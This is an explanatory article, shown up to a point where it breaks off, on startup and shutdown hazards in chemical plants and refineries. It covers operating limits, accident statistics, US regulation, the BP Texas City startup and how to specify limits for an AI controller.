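# Startup and shutdown hazards in process plants, and how to specify them for an AI controller

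## Operating limits and what changes during startup and shutdown

Startup and shutdown hazards are the dangers that arise while a chemical plant or oil refinery moves between standing idle and running normally. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) defines a startup as a planned series of steps from the idle state to normal operation, and a shutdown as the reverse. Startups and shutdowns take up a small part of a plant's life but account for a disproportionate share of its serious accidents. Yet the numerical limits that define safe operation mostly apply to a plant that is already running. Anyone specifying an AI controller faces the same gap, because the existing limits are the obvious ones to start from.

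### Steady running and its limits

A continuous plant takes in feed and makes product without a break. Most such plants are idle for 5% of the year or less, according to Process Improvement Institute's *Efficient PHA of Non Continuous Operating Modes*. Material flows through heaters, reactors and columns, where control loops hold the temperature, pressure, flow or level near a target called the setpoint. A loop consists of a sensor, a controller and usually a valve. If the level in a drum rises above its setpoint, the controller opens the outlet valve a little further.

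At Marathon's renewable diesel plant in Martinez, California, one of the reactors removes oxygen from fats and vegetable oils by reacting them with hydrogen at about 680 pounds per square inch. The reaction needs an inlet temperature of 500 to 700 °F, and part of the heat comes from a fired heater, a large box with burners in its floor and process tubes along its walls (CSB, 2025). The tube metal could reach 780 °F in normal operation. Its design temperature was 1,120 °F, above which the tubes might not hold the process pressure. The heater also had a minimum flow, because the fluid in the tubes carries heat away from the metal, and the tubes can overheat and burst if the flow is too low.

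Figures like the 1,120 °F and the minimum flow are safe operating limits, the documented upper and lower values of temperature, pressure, level, flow or composition beyond which operation is unsafe. In Chemical Processing's *Process Safety Management Audits Find Confusion Common*, process safety consultants Jim Klein and Jim Thompson distinguish them from a narrower set of operating limits. In their example, a process normally runs between 100 and 120 °C. Outside that range, operators troubleshoot or the control system corrects the deviation automatically. This response zone ends at the safe limit, and the time available in it may be very short. Some processes have a further buffer between the safe limit and the worst consequences, but many have none. Klein and Thompson warn that companies do not always call the outer values "safe operating limits", so an auditor has to find out what a given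 table means.

The company that runs the plant sets the limits using manufacturers' design data and engineering codes, and it has to allow for how the equipment connects. Louisiana Law Blog gives the example of two vessels rated at 250 and 275 pounds per square inch. If fluid can pass between them, the lower rating may be the limit for both. A large process can need hundreds of these limits.

Several devices help keep a deviation from becoming an accident. An alarm prompts the operator to respond. An interlock acts without the operator, tripping equipment or blocking a command when a set condition is met. At Martinez, the interlock cut the main fuel to all the burners when it detected too little flow. A relief valve opens at a set pressure and lets material out before the vessel fails, though the discharge can itself be hazardous. All of these devices essentially compare a present reading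 with a fixed number.

That comparison is easy to write down. Let x(t) be the list of a plant's readings at time t, and give each reading xᵢ a lower limit lᵢ and an upper limit uᵢ. The static operating envelope is then the set

E = {x : lᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ uᵢ for every i},

and the plant counts as safe at time t if x(t) lies in E. Nothing that happened before t enters into the test, and a quantity without a sensor has no place in the list at all. During steady running this is usually a reasonable bargain. The valves have been in the same positions for weeks, the slow processes have mostly settled, and the recent past looks like the present, so ignoring it costs little.

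### What counts as a transition

Vaughen (2020), in *Understanding and managing the risk during transient operations*, defines a transient operation as the time when a process is moving from one operating state to another. Vaughen counts ten startup and shutdown modes across normal, abnormal and emergency operations. Vaughen also finalized a book about these modes, *Guidelines for Process Safety During the Transient Operating Mode* (2021), from the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an industry-supported arm of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers.

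The book's chapter headings divide startups and shutdowns slightly more finely than the count of ten. They cover five kinds of shutdown, each with the startup that follows it: normal shutdown, planned shutdown of a process unit for project work, shutdown of a whole facility, unscheduled shutdown and emergency shutdown. They also cover the initial startup and the end-of-life shutdown, which each happen once in a plant's life.

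A plant needs many kinds of startup procedure because a startup depends on the shutdown before it. An emergency shutdown may have damaged equipment or left it in a safe state that differs from the usual one. The conference abstract *Understanding and Managing the Risk during Transient Operations* (2020) raises the question of whether the restart needs its own procedure. From an unusual starting point, the ordinary startup procedure may go wrong even when the crew carries out every step correctly.

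Sources disagree about what counts as a transient operation. CCPS leaves out a major grade change in a polymer reactor and a refinery's switch from summer to winter operation, reasoning that plants practise these changes routinely, have good procedures for them and usually make them without shutting down. Scott Ostrowski and Kelly Keim, safety engineers at ExxonMobil Chemical, use a much broader definition in Chemical Processing's *Tame Your Transient Operations*, which includes unusual grade changes, running with a major pump out of service, lighting a fired heater and emergency responses to critical alarms. Any figure for the share of accidents that happen during transient operations therefore depends on the definition used.

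### What differs from steady running

To start a complex unit, operators must establish stable flows, levels, temperatures and pressures. CSB's *After Harvey*, a safety alert for plants restarting after the 2017 hurricane, points out that many activities go on at once during startup and that operators run many automatic systems under manual control. A controller tuned for full production can behave badly near zero flow, so an operator moves the valve instead.

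Instruments can also be unreliable during startup and shutdown. A flow meter sized for full rates may be of little use at very low flow, and a level gauge calibrated for hot liquid can misread the same liquid when it is cold. In 2008, Bayer CropScience restarted a pesticide unit in Institute, West Virginia, after replacing its control system. CSB found that workers had not tested or calibrated the equipment. A runaway reaction blew up a vessel and killed two people. At Martinez, the low-flow interlock was in place during the 2023 startup, but it did not prevent the accident because neither the instruments nor the staff detected the low flow.

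Other protections are off because the plant couldn't start with them on. A trip that stops a pump when its discharge pressure is low would stop it at every startup, since the pressure is zero until the pump runs. Engineers therefore allow a bypass for the first moments, and several bypasses can be in force during a startup. It is dangerous to forget to remove one, or to add another because the startup is going badly. The CSB warns specifically against bypassing critical safety devices to troubleshoot during startups and shutdowns.

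The remaining protection comes from people, many of them out in the plant turning valves by hand. Ostrowski and Keim write that the operator and the written procedure are often the key layer of protection in transient operations, and that operators are getting less practice. Experienced staff are retiring, and their successors have fewer startups to learn from because better maintenance has made units more reliable and lengthened the intervals between major overhauls.

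### Four ways a static envelope fails

The right limit can depend on the plant's operating mode, a stage such as purging, heating or running that has its own purpose and valve positions. The Martinez reactor needs an inlet temperature of at least 500 °F to run, but it is cold when it starts up from idle. A lower limit of 500 °F would flag every such startup as unsafe, while an envelope wide enough to allow a cold reactor would fail to flag a running one that had become too cold. The natural solution is to define a separate envelope Eₘ for each mode m, along with a reliable way to determine which mode the plant is in.

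The order of actions can matter too. At PBF Energy's refinery in Delaware City, Delaware, in September 2020, operators had opened six valves to the air so that nitrogen could sweep the oxygen out of a unit before startup. A control valve then let in hydrocarbons, mostly butane, while the six vents were still open, and a fired heater about 100 feet from one of them ignited the gas. CSB's *Incident Reports* (2025) gives the cause as an inadvertent valve alignment and adds that the startup procedure did not specify the steps for removing the oxygen. Open vents are correct during a purge and hydrocarbons are normal during operation, so the danger came from letting in the hydrocarbons before the vents were closed.

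About three weeks earlier, a storage tank at Chevron's refinery in Pasadena, Texas, had failed in a way that depended even more clearly on what had happened to it before. The tank held vacuum residuum, the heaviest fraction of crude oil. During an emergency shutdown, light crude flowed into it, and after the restart the next morning, hotter residuum than usual flowed in. The heat turned the light oil to vapour faster than the vents could release it, and the roof tore open. Chevron's investigation found that the vents were correctly sized for every filling and draining scenario, so they were adequate for the tank's intended contents, but the previous day's shutdown had changed what was in it.

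A hazard may depend on elapsed time or the rate of change. CSB's *Chevron Phillips February 15, 2021 Sweeny, Texas* (2021) gives the probable cause of an explosion as the failure of a fired-heater tube from thermal stress during a rapid shutdown. The metal was cooling, so it was moving away from any upper temperature limit.

The rate was only part of the mechanism. The tubes of such heaters collect coke, a layer of solid carbon, on their inner walls. Winter Storm Uri had cut the Sweeny plant's utilities and gas supplies, and Chevron Phillips shut heaters down without first removing the coke. Further upsets then stopped the fuel gas entirely. The tube metal cooled faster than the coke inside it, and the stress broke the wall. A valve to downstream equipment had stayed open, so hydrogen and hydrocarbon gas flowed backwards into the heater tubes for about half an hour before the tube ruptured.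 The gas escaped into the firebox and exploded, probably ignited by hot insulation. This account comes from the company's own investigation, which found the role of the coke likely but not certain. CSB's *Chevron Phillips February 15, 2021 Port Arthur, Texas* (2021) records that nearly seven hours later gas caught fire in a heater at the company's Port Arthur plant, where the same storm had shut down the boilers and reduced the steam supply.

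One could add a limit on the cooling rate, |dT/dt| ≤ r, where T is the tube metal temperature. But r should presumably be lower for a coked tube than for a clean one, and the amount of coke depends on how the heater has run since its last cleaning. Setting the rate limit therefore also requires some of the heater's operating history.

Slow changes can be as dangerous as fast ones. In October 2002, a distillation column exploded at First Chemical Corporation's plant in Pascagoula, Mississippi, five weeks after the company had shut it down. The company believed the column was isolated and on standby, but steam leaking through manual valves was heating 1,200 gallons of mononitrotoluene left inside, which began to decompose in the days before the explosion. A hold state, a point where a sequence can safely pause, needs a time limit because a condition that is harmless for an hour may become dangerous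 over a month.

A hazard may also be something nobody measures. In Chemical Processing's *What Is the Best Way to Manage Transient Operations* (2024), Trish Kerin, then director of the safety centre at the Institution of Chemical Engineers, recalls walking through a gas plant shortly before a restart and noticing a flange with no gasket. A check of every flange opened during the shutdown then found nine or ten like it. Before gas enters the pipes, the pressure and temperature readings are the same with or without the gaskets.

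This last kind of failure can also happen during steady running. The CSB reports that a pulp digester at the Pixelle paper mill in Jay, Maine, burst in April 2020 while its pressure and temperature were within the normal range. Corrosion had cracked the welds, and the crack that started the failure had gone through roughly 70% of the wall. The static envelope is therefore imperfect in every operating mode, but it is worse during transitions because they change many unmeasured things at once, from what a tank contains to whether a joint has its gasket.

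Adding the operating mode, a record of completed steps, a timer and a computed rate of change to the readings turns most of the cases above into questions about whether an enlarged x(t) lies in an enlarged envelope E. Somebody still has to work out the new limits, which no longer fit in a table with one upper and one lower value per instrument. Temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and time, is one way to write them. The added readings don't help with a missing gasket or an unknown thickness of coke, which call for an inspection, a new sensor or a model good enough to infer what is there.

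### What the US rule requires

The main US rule is 29 CFR 1910.119, the process safety management standard of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). It applies to processes that hold more than threshold quantities of listed dangerous chemicals, and to most processes with 10,000 pounds or more of flammable gas or liquid. The standard covers limits and procedures in separate places (eCFR, *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, 2025).

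Paragraph (d) requires the employer to compile written information about the process, including "safe upper and lower limits for such items as temperatures, pressures, flows or compositions". The employer must also evaluate the consequences of deviations. The list omits level and rates of change, though "such items as" allows for both.

Paragraph (f) requires written operating procedures with steps for each of seven operating phases: initial startup, normal operations, temporary operations, emergency shutdown, emergency operations, normal shutdown, and startup after a turnaround (a scheduled maintenance shutdown) or an emergency shutdown. It lists operating limits as a separate item, along with the consequences of deviating from them and the steps to correct or avoid a deviation.

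Neither paragraph requires separate limits for each phase. The words "for each operating phase" apply only to the steps, so an employer could follow the letter of the text with seven sets of steps and a single table of limits. One could argue that separate limits are still needed, because the procedures must also give clear instructions for conducting each activity safely, and startup instructions could hardly do that with limits that make sense only at full production. But that is an inference from a general duty. eCFR's *Operating procedures* (2026) shows that the Environmental Protection Agency's parallel rule also requires steps for each phase.

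OSHA's *Compliance Guidelines and Recommendations for Process Safety Management (Nonmandatory)* explains that startup and shutdown require different parameters from normal operation. Operating instructions should make the distinction clear, including the allowances for heating a unit and the proper way to raise its temperature. The document also states that it neither adds to nor reduces the standard's requirements. OSHA therefore recommends mode-dependent limits, but its standard does not expressly require them.

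The standard has a similar gap just before startup. It requires a pre-startup safety review for new facilities, and for modified ones if the change is significant enough to alter the written process information. It does not require one for an ordinary restart after a trip.

### Holding an AI controller to a specification

An AI controller is software that learns or reasons and chooses setpoints, valve commands or the steps of a procedure. The definition excludes conventional control loops, as well as interlocks, whose logic engineers fix in advance. It also excludes monitoring software. Kerin suggests that AI could detect an abnormal rate of temperature rise sooner than a person can, but if the system only flags the rise, operators still decide how to respond.

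*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes controlling such software through an approach called guaranteed safe AI, which has three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings, including the uncertainties. The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification, which may be a formal proof or an upper bound on the probability of a violation. The paper argues that testing alone cannot give this assurance, since testers may fail to find a serious fault. But the guarantee holds only relative to the world model, so the paper requires the model to cover every future effect that bears on the specification, and to err on the side of caution where feasible. For a process plant, the most readily available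 specification is the static envelope E. A verifier using only E could correctly certify a shutdown as fast as the one at Sweeny, provided the readings stayed within their limits. Even with a limit on thermal stress in the specification, the proof would be worth little if the world model left out the coke.

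## How many accidents happen during transitions

Estimates of the share of serious process accidents that happen during transitions range from 8% to about 70%. Most of the spread comes from differences in which operations count as transitions and which accidents are included. Any estimate of how much more dangerous an hour of startup is than an hour of normal operation also depends on how much time plants spend in transition, and the figures for that are little better than guesses.

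### The origin of "five times" and "50 percent"

CSB's digest of startup and shutdown incidents gives both of the commonly quoted figures. The first is that process safety incidents occur five times more often during startup than during normal operations. CSB credits this to CCPS, citing its 1995 book *Guidelines for Safe Process Operations and Maintenance*, which in turn cites the 1992 edition of a list of large property losses from the insurance broker Marsh & McLennan. So the evidence is more than thirty years old and comes from accidents that destroyed a lot of property. The digest does not give the number of accidents or say whether "five times more often" compares hourly rates or totals.

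Neither reading of "five times" works well. CSB also writes, again crediting CCPS, that the majority of incidents occur during startup. If startup has more incidents than normal running but only five times the hourly rate, then plants must spend more than one hour starting up for every five hours of running. No continuous plant spends that much time starting up. If startup has five times as many incidents in total, it accounts for five-sixths of the two combined, far above any count described below. The two statements may rest on different data, but "five times" is not safe to use as a measured rate.

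The second figure is that 50 percent of process safety incidents occur during startups, shutdowns and other infrequent events. CSB attributes it to a 2010 study of incidents in the refining industry, but the source is the *Chemical Processing* article by the ExxonMobil engineers Ostrowski and Keim, on a method for reviewing procedures. They write that a typical refining or petrochemical site spends less than 10 percent of its time in transient operations, yet more than half of its process safety incidents occur then. For this they cite three 1998 articles by I. M. Duguid in the *Loss Prevention Bulletin*, on past incidents in the oil, chemical and petrochemical industries.

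CSB's version of the claim differs from the original. It gives the figure as "50 percent" instead of "50+%" and applies it to one industry instead of three. Ostrowski and Keim are also slightly inconsistent, applying the figure to process safety incidents in general at the start of their article but only to medium- and higher-risk ones at the end. They define transient operations so broadly that the figure covers more than startups and shutdowns.

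### A hundred large losses

*An Analysis of Common Causes of Major Losses* (Jarvis and Goddard, 2017) provides much stronger evidence because it explains how the accidents were counted. Jarvis and Goddard, both insurance risk engineers, took 100 fires and explosions at onshore oil, gas and petrochemical sites between 1996 and 2015 from a loss database kept by the broker Willis. Each had cost more than $50 million in property damage and insured business interruption, and the largest had cost $1.5 billion. Fifty-one were at refineries and 28 at petrochemical plants. The database entries were anonymous, so Jarvis and Goddard first had to identify the accident behind each one. They then judged the causes from insurers' reports and public sources.

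They assigned each loss to one of four operating modes:

- **Normal:** the plant was in a steady state and within its normal operating limits.
- **Maintenance:** a maintenance job with direct relevance to the loss was under way. This includes preparing the plant for the job and returning it to service.
- **Non-routine or infrequent:** the plant was doing something planned but occasional, such as a startup, a planned shutdown or a switch between pieces of equipment. Batch operations, grade changes and storage tank line-ups also belong here.
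- **Abnormal or unplanned:** the plant was in an upset, outside its safe operating limits or responding to an emergency.

Jarvis and Goddard use "transient" to cover both the non-routine and abnormal modes. These two categories closely resemble those in an article they cite by Ostrowski and Keim.

The paper also separates out mechanical-integrity failures, in which a pipe, vessel, joint or seal gave way through corrosion or a similar mechanism. It excludes failures caused by running outside the safe operating limits from this group. Mechanical-integrity failures accounted for 43 of the losses, and 72% of them happened in normal running, compared with 9% of the other 57 losses. The paper gives the operating modes as percentages of each group, which convert to whole numbers of losses as follows.

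| Operating mode | Mechanical-integrity failures | Other losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 31 | 5 | 36 |
| Maintenance | 1 | 16 | 17 |
| Non-routine or infrequent | 8 | 22 | 30 |
| Abnormal or unplanned | 3 | 14 | 17 |
| Total | 43 | 57 | 100 |

The transient total is therefore 47. A separate list in the paper of what was happening before each transient loss adds up to the same counts, 30 and 17, so rounding did not distort the conversion.

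By definition, the plant was inside its normal operating limits in all 36 normal-running losses, so a monitor that compared readings with those limits would have had nothing to flag before the release. But 31 of the 36 were mechanical-integrity failures, which call mostly for better inspection and materials. A controller that chose different setpoints would have prevented few of them, except where the way the plant ran had sped up corrosion.

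Startup accounts for 19 of the 47 transient losses and equipment switching for nine. Switching includes tasks such as changing over coke drums or parallel pumps and redirecting flow between storage tanks. Another eight losses followed a power failure, an equipment trip or the loss of steam or cooling water, and four began with a blockage. Jarvis and Goddard list only two as starting with an excursion beyond a safe operating limit. Many of the other plants presumably crossed some limit before they failed, but only after something else had gone wrong.

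None of the losses happened during a planned shutdown, but this doesn't show that shutdowns are harmless. Unplanned shutdowns appear elsewhere in the list, under power failures and trips. Jarvis and Goddard also recorded the mode at the time of the loss, so if a shutdown leaves the wrong material in a vessel and the vessel fails at the next startup, it counts as a startup loss. The Chevron tank in Pasadena, for example, received light crude during a shutdown and tore open after the restart.

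In the startup losses, the common failings were not following procedures, having no checklists, poor shift handovers and too few staff. Several furnace losses involved manual fuel gas valves that operators worked without a formal checklist for the correct order. In 19 of the 100 losses across all operating modes, a safety-critical device was unavailable or failed. Poor testing or maintenance explains 13 of these, and in the other six someone had deliberately bypassed or disabled the device. In two losses, the bypass had become a routine part of the operating procedure. The paper does not split these 19 losses by operating mode, so the number of bypasses during startup is unknown.

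Clarke (2022), in *The Hazards of Transient Operations*, extended the collection to 140 losses, up to 2021, but the percentages Clarke gives still come from the original 100. According to Clarke, 57% of losses were primarily "operations-related", and 63% of those happened in transient operation. These are the 57 losses in the table that were not mechanical-integrity failures, 36 of them transient. "Operations-related" is a loose label, because Jarvis and Goddard named operating practices or the control of maintenance work as the primary failure in only 46 of the 57. For the other 11, they named hazard analysis, the management of changes or safety devices.

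Bridges and Marshall (2016), in *Necessity of Performing Hazard Evaluations (PHAs) of Non-normal Modes of Operation*, report a higher share from a different list, with 69% of 47 major accidents between 1987 and 2010 happening during non-routine operation. (Jarvis and Goddard's transient losses also number 47, by coincidence.) The count was presumably 32 or 33, since no whole number is exactly 69% of 47. Bridges works for the consultancy Process Improvement Institute, and Marshall worked for OSHA. They also cite a range of 60% to 75% for 1970 to 1989, and a poll in which more than 50 of the consultancy's clients put the share of their moderate and major accidents at 70%. The poll deserves some caution because the consultancy carries out the kind of hazard study that the paper recommends.

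Most of the gap between 69% and 47% comes from a difference in categories. Bridges and Marshall count maintenance on a running plant as non-routine, while Jarvis and Goddard count maintenance separately from transient operations. Adding Jarvis and Goddard's 17 maintenance losses to their 47 transient ones raises their figure from 47% to 64%.

### From shares to hourly rates

A share of accidents says little about danger until one knows the share of time. Suppose a plant spends a fraction f of its time in transition and the rest in normal running. If T losses happen in transition and N in normal running, the ratio of the two hourly rates is

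R = (T / f) ÷ (N / (1 − f)).

With Jarvis and Goddard's 47 and 36 losses and f = 0.10, the ratio is (47 / 0.10) ÷ (36 / 0.90) = 470 ÷ 40, or about 12. With f = 0.05, it is about 25. The calculation leaves out the maintenance losses and treats all time outside transitions as normal running.

The result also depends on which losses are included. All eight mechanical-integrity failures in the non-routine row happened at startup, when changing conditions exposed weaknesses that nobody had noticed during steady running. One could argue that they belong under steady running, when the damage built up, which would change the counts to 39 and 44. Excluding all mechanical-integrity failures, to focus on what a controller might prevent, would leave 36 transient losses against five.

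| Share of time in transition | All losses (47 against 36) | Eight startup failures moved to normal running (39 against 44) | Without mechanical-integrity failures (36 against 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 4 | 29 |
| 10% | 12 | 8 | 65 |
| 5% | 25 | 17 | 137 |

In every cell, transitions come out more dangerous per hour than normal running, by a factor of 4 to 137. The last column is the most relevant to control but the least stable, because its ratios are based on only five losses in normal running. One more such loss would cut the 65 to 54. The first column is more stable. At a time share of 10%, chance alone would allow a ratio of roughly 8 to 18 if the losses are independent random events.

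The share of time spent in transitions is a bigger problem than chance, because none of these sources measured it. Ostrowski and Keim give "less than 10%" for a typical site, without plant records or a method of calculation. The 5% is Bridges and Marshall's upper figure for the time a typical continuous plant stands idle, which is different from the time it spends in transitions. A plant could be down for 18 days, or 5% of a year, and spend only a few of them shutting down and starting up.

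The true share of time might also be larger than 10% under Jarvis and Goddard's definition, because their transient category includes batch operations and tank line-ups, which some sites carry out all the time. For a refinery with a busy tank farm, the 20% row may be more accurate. Comparing the share of time with the share of losses is valid only if both use the same definition of transient operation.

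This problem affects Bridges and Marshall's claim that a major accident is 30 to 50 times more likely during startup, shutdown or online maintenance. The formula above gives 42 for their 69% and a time share of 5%, which is within their range. But the 69% includes accidents during online maintenance, while the 5% leaves out the hours spent on it because the plant is running at the time. The ratio is therefore too high by an unknown amount.

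Jarvis and Goddard's loss data suggest that CCPS's "five times" is too low as an hourly ratio for startup alone. The data include 19 losses at startup and 36 in normal running, so the ratio would be five only if plants spent about a tenth as long starting up as running, or roughly five weeks a year. A continuous plant that starts up once a year and takes several days to do so would have a much higher ratio.

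An hourly rate is an awkward measure of startup risk in any case. If a crew took twice as long over the same startup and the chance of an accident stayed the same, the hourly rate would halve without anyone being safer. Risk per startup avoids this problem and can be calculated without the time share. If each plant starts up once for every year of normal running, one startup carries as much risk of a major loss as 19/36 of a year of running, or a little over six months. If it starts up once every four years, one startup carries as much risk as about two years of running. Calculating the actual figure requires a count of startups, which the sources do not give either, but a company could find that in its own logs. The count must include startups of individual equipment as well as whole plants, because Jarvis and Goddard's 19 losses cover both.

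### Lower counts from CSB

CSB's *After Katrina* (2005) warned Gulf Coast plants about restarting after the hurricane. It states that three of the 38 significant process incidents CSB had investigated since 1998 (8%) occurred during the startup of continuous equipment. Three months later, CCPS repeated the figure in *Startup Hazards* (2005), a one-page bulletin for plant workers, although CSB credits CCPS with the claims of "a majority" and "five times".

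The share is low partly because it counts only startups of continuous equipment. CSB mentions other incidents during the startup of batch processes and during maintenance after a power outage, but gives no numbers for them. The 38 also include accidents at batch plants, which could not have counted as startups of continuous equipment. Even so, 8% may be disproportionate. If startup takes 2% of the time, accidents are about four times as frequent per hour during startup as during everything else. The three startup accidents were also unusually deadly, killing 22 people and injuring more than 170 in total.

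CSB has since published a larger set of cases. Since March 2020, it has required companies to report any accidental release of a regulated or extremely hazardous substance that causes a death, a serious injury or substantial property damage. In January 2025, it began publishing summaries of these reports, with a first volume of 26 events (CSB, 2025). The summaries do not label the operating mode, so the count here includes a release if it happened during a startup, restart, shutdown or preparation for startup, or followed directly from one. It excludes maintenance on idle equipment and shutdowns that operators began in response to the accident.

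By this rule, seven of the 30 incidents in CSB's Volume 3 and two of the 13 in Volume 4 qualify, for a total of nine out of 43 (21%). The seven include the Chevron tank, the open vents at Delaware City, and the restarts of a paper machine and of a refrigeration compressor at a poultry plant. Four of the first 21 summaries in Volume 2 qualify (19%). A fifth, at Daikin's plant in Decatur, Alabama, would qualify if returning a single drying tower to service counts as a startup. Operators there purged the tower with gas that contained a toxic impurity, and two of them died.

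About one in five is well below the half that CSB quotes in its digest, but close to Jarvis and Goddard's figure for startup alone, 19 losses in 100. Their total reaches 47 only when it includes equipment switching, blockages, utility failures and other upsets. The two sources are therefore compatible, and "half of all accidents" seems to describe irregular operation in general. A fifth is a better estimate for startups and shutdowns in the ordinary sense. If transitions take up 5% to 10% of the time, nine of 43 would mean an hourly accident rate two to five times that of all other time, including maintenance.

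Small changes to the rule would alter the count. The nitrogen purge at Delaware City was part of returning a unit to service after maintenance, as was the work that led to an explosion in December 2023 at SABIC's plastics plant in Mount Vernon, Indiana. Jarvis and Goddard would probably have classified both as maintenance, which would reduce the count to seven of 43. But their transient category would include cases that the rule excludes, such as the one at the Atalco alumina refinery in Gramercy, Louisiana, where operators blew compressed air into a blocked drain line and hot caustic slurry erupted from the tank above it.

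The transitions in Volumes 3 and 4 look less important when ranked by harm. None of the four deaths in the two volumes occurred in the nine transition incidents. Seven of the nine have damage estimates, totaling about $198 million, or 7% of the roughly $2.8 billion for all incidents. Two other accidents, which cost more than $900 million each, make up about two-thirds of the damage. A corroded pipe burst during normal operation at ONEOK's plant in Medford, Oklahoma, and contract workers at PBF Energy's Martinez refinery opened the wrong flange while preparing for maintenance. With so few cases, one or two accidents determine the transitions' share of the damage, just as three startups determined the death toll in CSB's 2005 count.

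The volumes also omit some reportable accidents. The 2023 heater fire at Marathon's renewable diesel plant in Martinez happened during a startup, but it has its own full CSB report and appears in neither Volume 3 nor Volume 4. If CSB tends to investigate the worst startup accidents separately, the volumes will understate how severe startup accidents are.

### What the selection leaves out

Jarvis and Goddard acknowledge that their $50 million threshold may leave out events that killed or injured people but did little damage. They considered only fires and explosions, so a toxic release like the one at Daikin would not appear, however large the loss. They also excluded natural catastrophes, which might leave out some shutdowns caused by storms and freezes.

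The CSB volumes give a rough idea of how such a threshold changes the mix of incidents. Only eight of the 43 incidents in Volumes 3 and 4 caused more than $50 million in property damage. Two of the eight happened during startup, four during maintenance or repairs, and two during steady running. The startup share of 25% is close to the 21% for all 43, so selecting by cost does not appear to inflate it, though eight cases are too few to show much. The threshold mainly raises the share of incidents during maintenance.

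Whatever threshold is used, sorting accidents by operating mode can label an accident as a startup accident even when the damage behind it built up slowly beforehand. In February 2022 a pipe ruptured while Dyno Nobel was starting its ammonia plant in Waggaman, Louisiana, causing $128 million in damage. The company found that the metal had been failing slowly through creep, the gradual stretching of hot metal under load. The pipe's shell had been running too hot, partly because its cooling jacket was sometimes only partly full of water. That December a nitric acid pump exploded at SABIC's Mount Vernon site during a restart after a winter storm. The acid had been softening the pump's plastic lining since January 2021. Technical guidance recommended replacing such pumps after 18 months, but the people who selected this one did not know about the guidance.

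Both accidents are correctly counted as startup accidents, because they happened during startup. A gentler startup might have delayed them, but replacing the worn part would have prevented them. The January 2023 fire at PBF Energy's refinery in Chalmette, Louisiana, is even harder to classify. CSB reports that a contractor's infrared scan four months earlier had shown a section of heater tube above 1,300 °F, and that the contractor took this for the temperature of scale on the outside of the tube. On the day of the fire, a problem elsewhere caused the unit to shut down automatically. Flow through the tubes stopped, but the fuel valve did not close fully, and the tube passed 1,400 °F. It burst as the heater was being restarted. PBF Energy concluded that the likely cause was a combination of long-term creep and the overheating during the shutdown. If accidents are counted by the operating mode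 at the time of the loss, this one is recorded only as a startup accident.

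## Vessels that filled with liquid during startup: Texas City 2005 and Kuraray 2018

To judge whether a written limit could have stopped an accident, we need to know which limits the company had set, what the instruments showed and what the procedure required operators to do. Counts of accidents by operating mode don't include this information, but CSB documented it for two startups in Texas, one at BP's refinery in Texas City and one at Kuraray America's plastics plant in Pasadena. In both, liquid collected in a vessel during a startup after maintenance, operators heated it, and flammable material escaped through the relief system.

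### Texas City: three hours of feed and no product

On March 23, 2005, after a month of maintenance, BP was restarting part of a unit that makes high-octane components for gasoline. CSB's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) reconstructs the startup almost minute by minute. The part being restarted was the raffinate splitter, a 170-foot distillation tower that separates raffinate, a mixture of light hydrocarbons, into a lighter and a heavier product. Feed enters near the middle. A pump circulates heavy liquid from the bottom through a furnace and back to heat the tower. The heavy product flows to storage through a level control valve.

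In normal operation, the liquid at the bottom of the tower is only a few feet deep, so BP measured the level only there. The level transmitter covered a 5-foot span that ended 9 feet above the base, about 5% of the way up the tower. One alarm sounded at 72% of the span (7.6 feet), and an independent switch was meant to sound a second at 7.9 feet. The only other level instrument was a sight glass that had been too dirty to read for several years, so nobody could tell how much liquid the tower held once the level rose above 9 feet.

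The night lead operator began filling the tower at 2:15 a.m. The first alarm sounded at 3:09. The second failed to sound because worn and misaligned parts had jammed its switch, and nobody noticed. The operator stopped at a reading of 99%, although the startup procedure called for 50%. A 99% reading should have meant a level of 8.95 feet, but the actual level was 13.3 feet. Crews usually filled above 50% because the level tended to drop sharply early in a startup, and running out of liquid would cut the flow to the furnace.

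The operator then shut off the feed and left the outlet valve closed for the next shift. This hold was improvised, because the procedure covered only a continuous startup and had no steps for pausing or resuming. The operator did not record which steps were complete, and the logbook had one vague line about bringing in raffinate.

From that line, the day board operator concluded that only the tower contained liquid, although the pipes and heat exchangers were full too. The board operator also understood an instruction to mean that the heavy product could not go to the storage tanks, while the crew outside thought it concerned the light product. At 9:40 the board operator opened the outlet for three minutes, then closed it. The flow meter kept showing an outflow of about 4,300 barrels a day, although little or no liquid was leaving.

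Feed resumed at 9:51 a.m. into a tower whose level already read 97%, and by 10:10 the feed rate was 20,000 barrels a day. The crew lit two furnace burners at 9:55 and two more at 11:16. No product left the tower until 12:59 p.m.

The first three columns of the table below come from the CSB. The last column is a rough estimate based on the feed rate and elapsed time. A feed of 20,000 barrels a day is 35,000 gallons an hour, and the tower holds about 911 gallons per foot, so the level rises about 38 feet an hour, starting at 13.3 feet.

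| Time | Transmitter reading | Actual level | Estimate from feed and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:16 a.m. | 93% (8.65 feet) | 67 feet | 68 feet |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% (8.4 feet) | 98 feet | 90 feet |
| 12:42 p.m. | 80% (8 feet) | 140 feet | 123 feet |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78% (7.9 feet) | 158 feet | 134 feet |

The estimate falls further below the actual level as the morning goes on because it leaves out the expansion of the liquid as it warmed. It would still have revealed the problem hours before the explosion, even with the faulty outlet meter. Subtracting the meter's false reading of 4,300 barrels a day still leaves the level rising by 30 feet an hour.

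The transmitter reading fell while the level rose because the transmitter infers the level from the buoyant force on a displacer, a weight hanging in the liquid. Once liquid covers the whole displacer, the reading depends only on the liquid's density. Hot raffinate is less dense than cold, so the reading dropped as the furnace warmed the tower. The technicians had also calibrated the transmitter for the wrong density. The board operator took the slowly falling reading as a normal sign that the tower was heating up.

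Comparing the feed and product flows would have been a better check. The control system had both figures but showed them on separate screens and did not calculate the difference, and neither the procedure nor the training told operators to calculate it. The board operator had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 consecutive days and was also running two other units. The only supervisor with experience of the unit left at 10:47 for a family emergency.

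### How the liquid reached the blowdown drum

At 12:41 the tower pressure reached 33 pounds per square inch (psi) because the rising liquid was compressing the nitrogen above it. The crew blamed overheating at the bottom of the tower, which had happened in earlier startups, and vented some gas. A minute later they cut the fuel to the furnace. The board operator, now worried about the lack of product flow, began opening the outlet valve.

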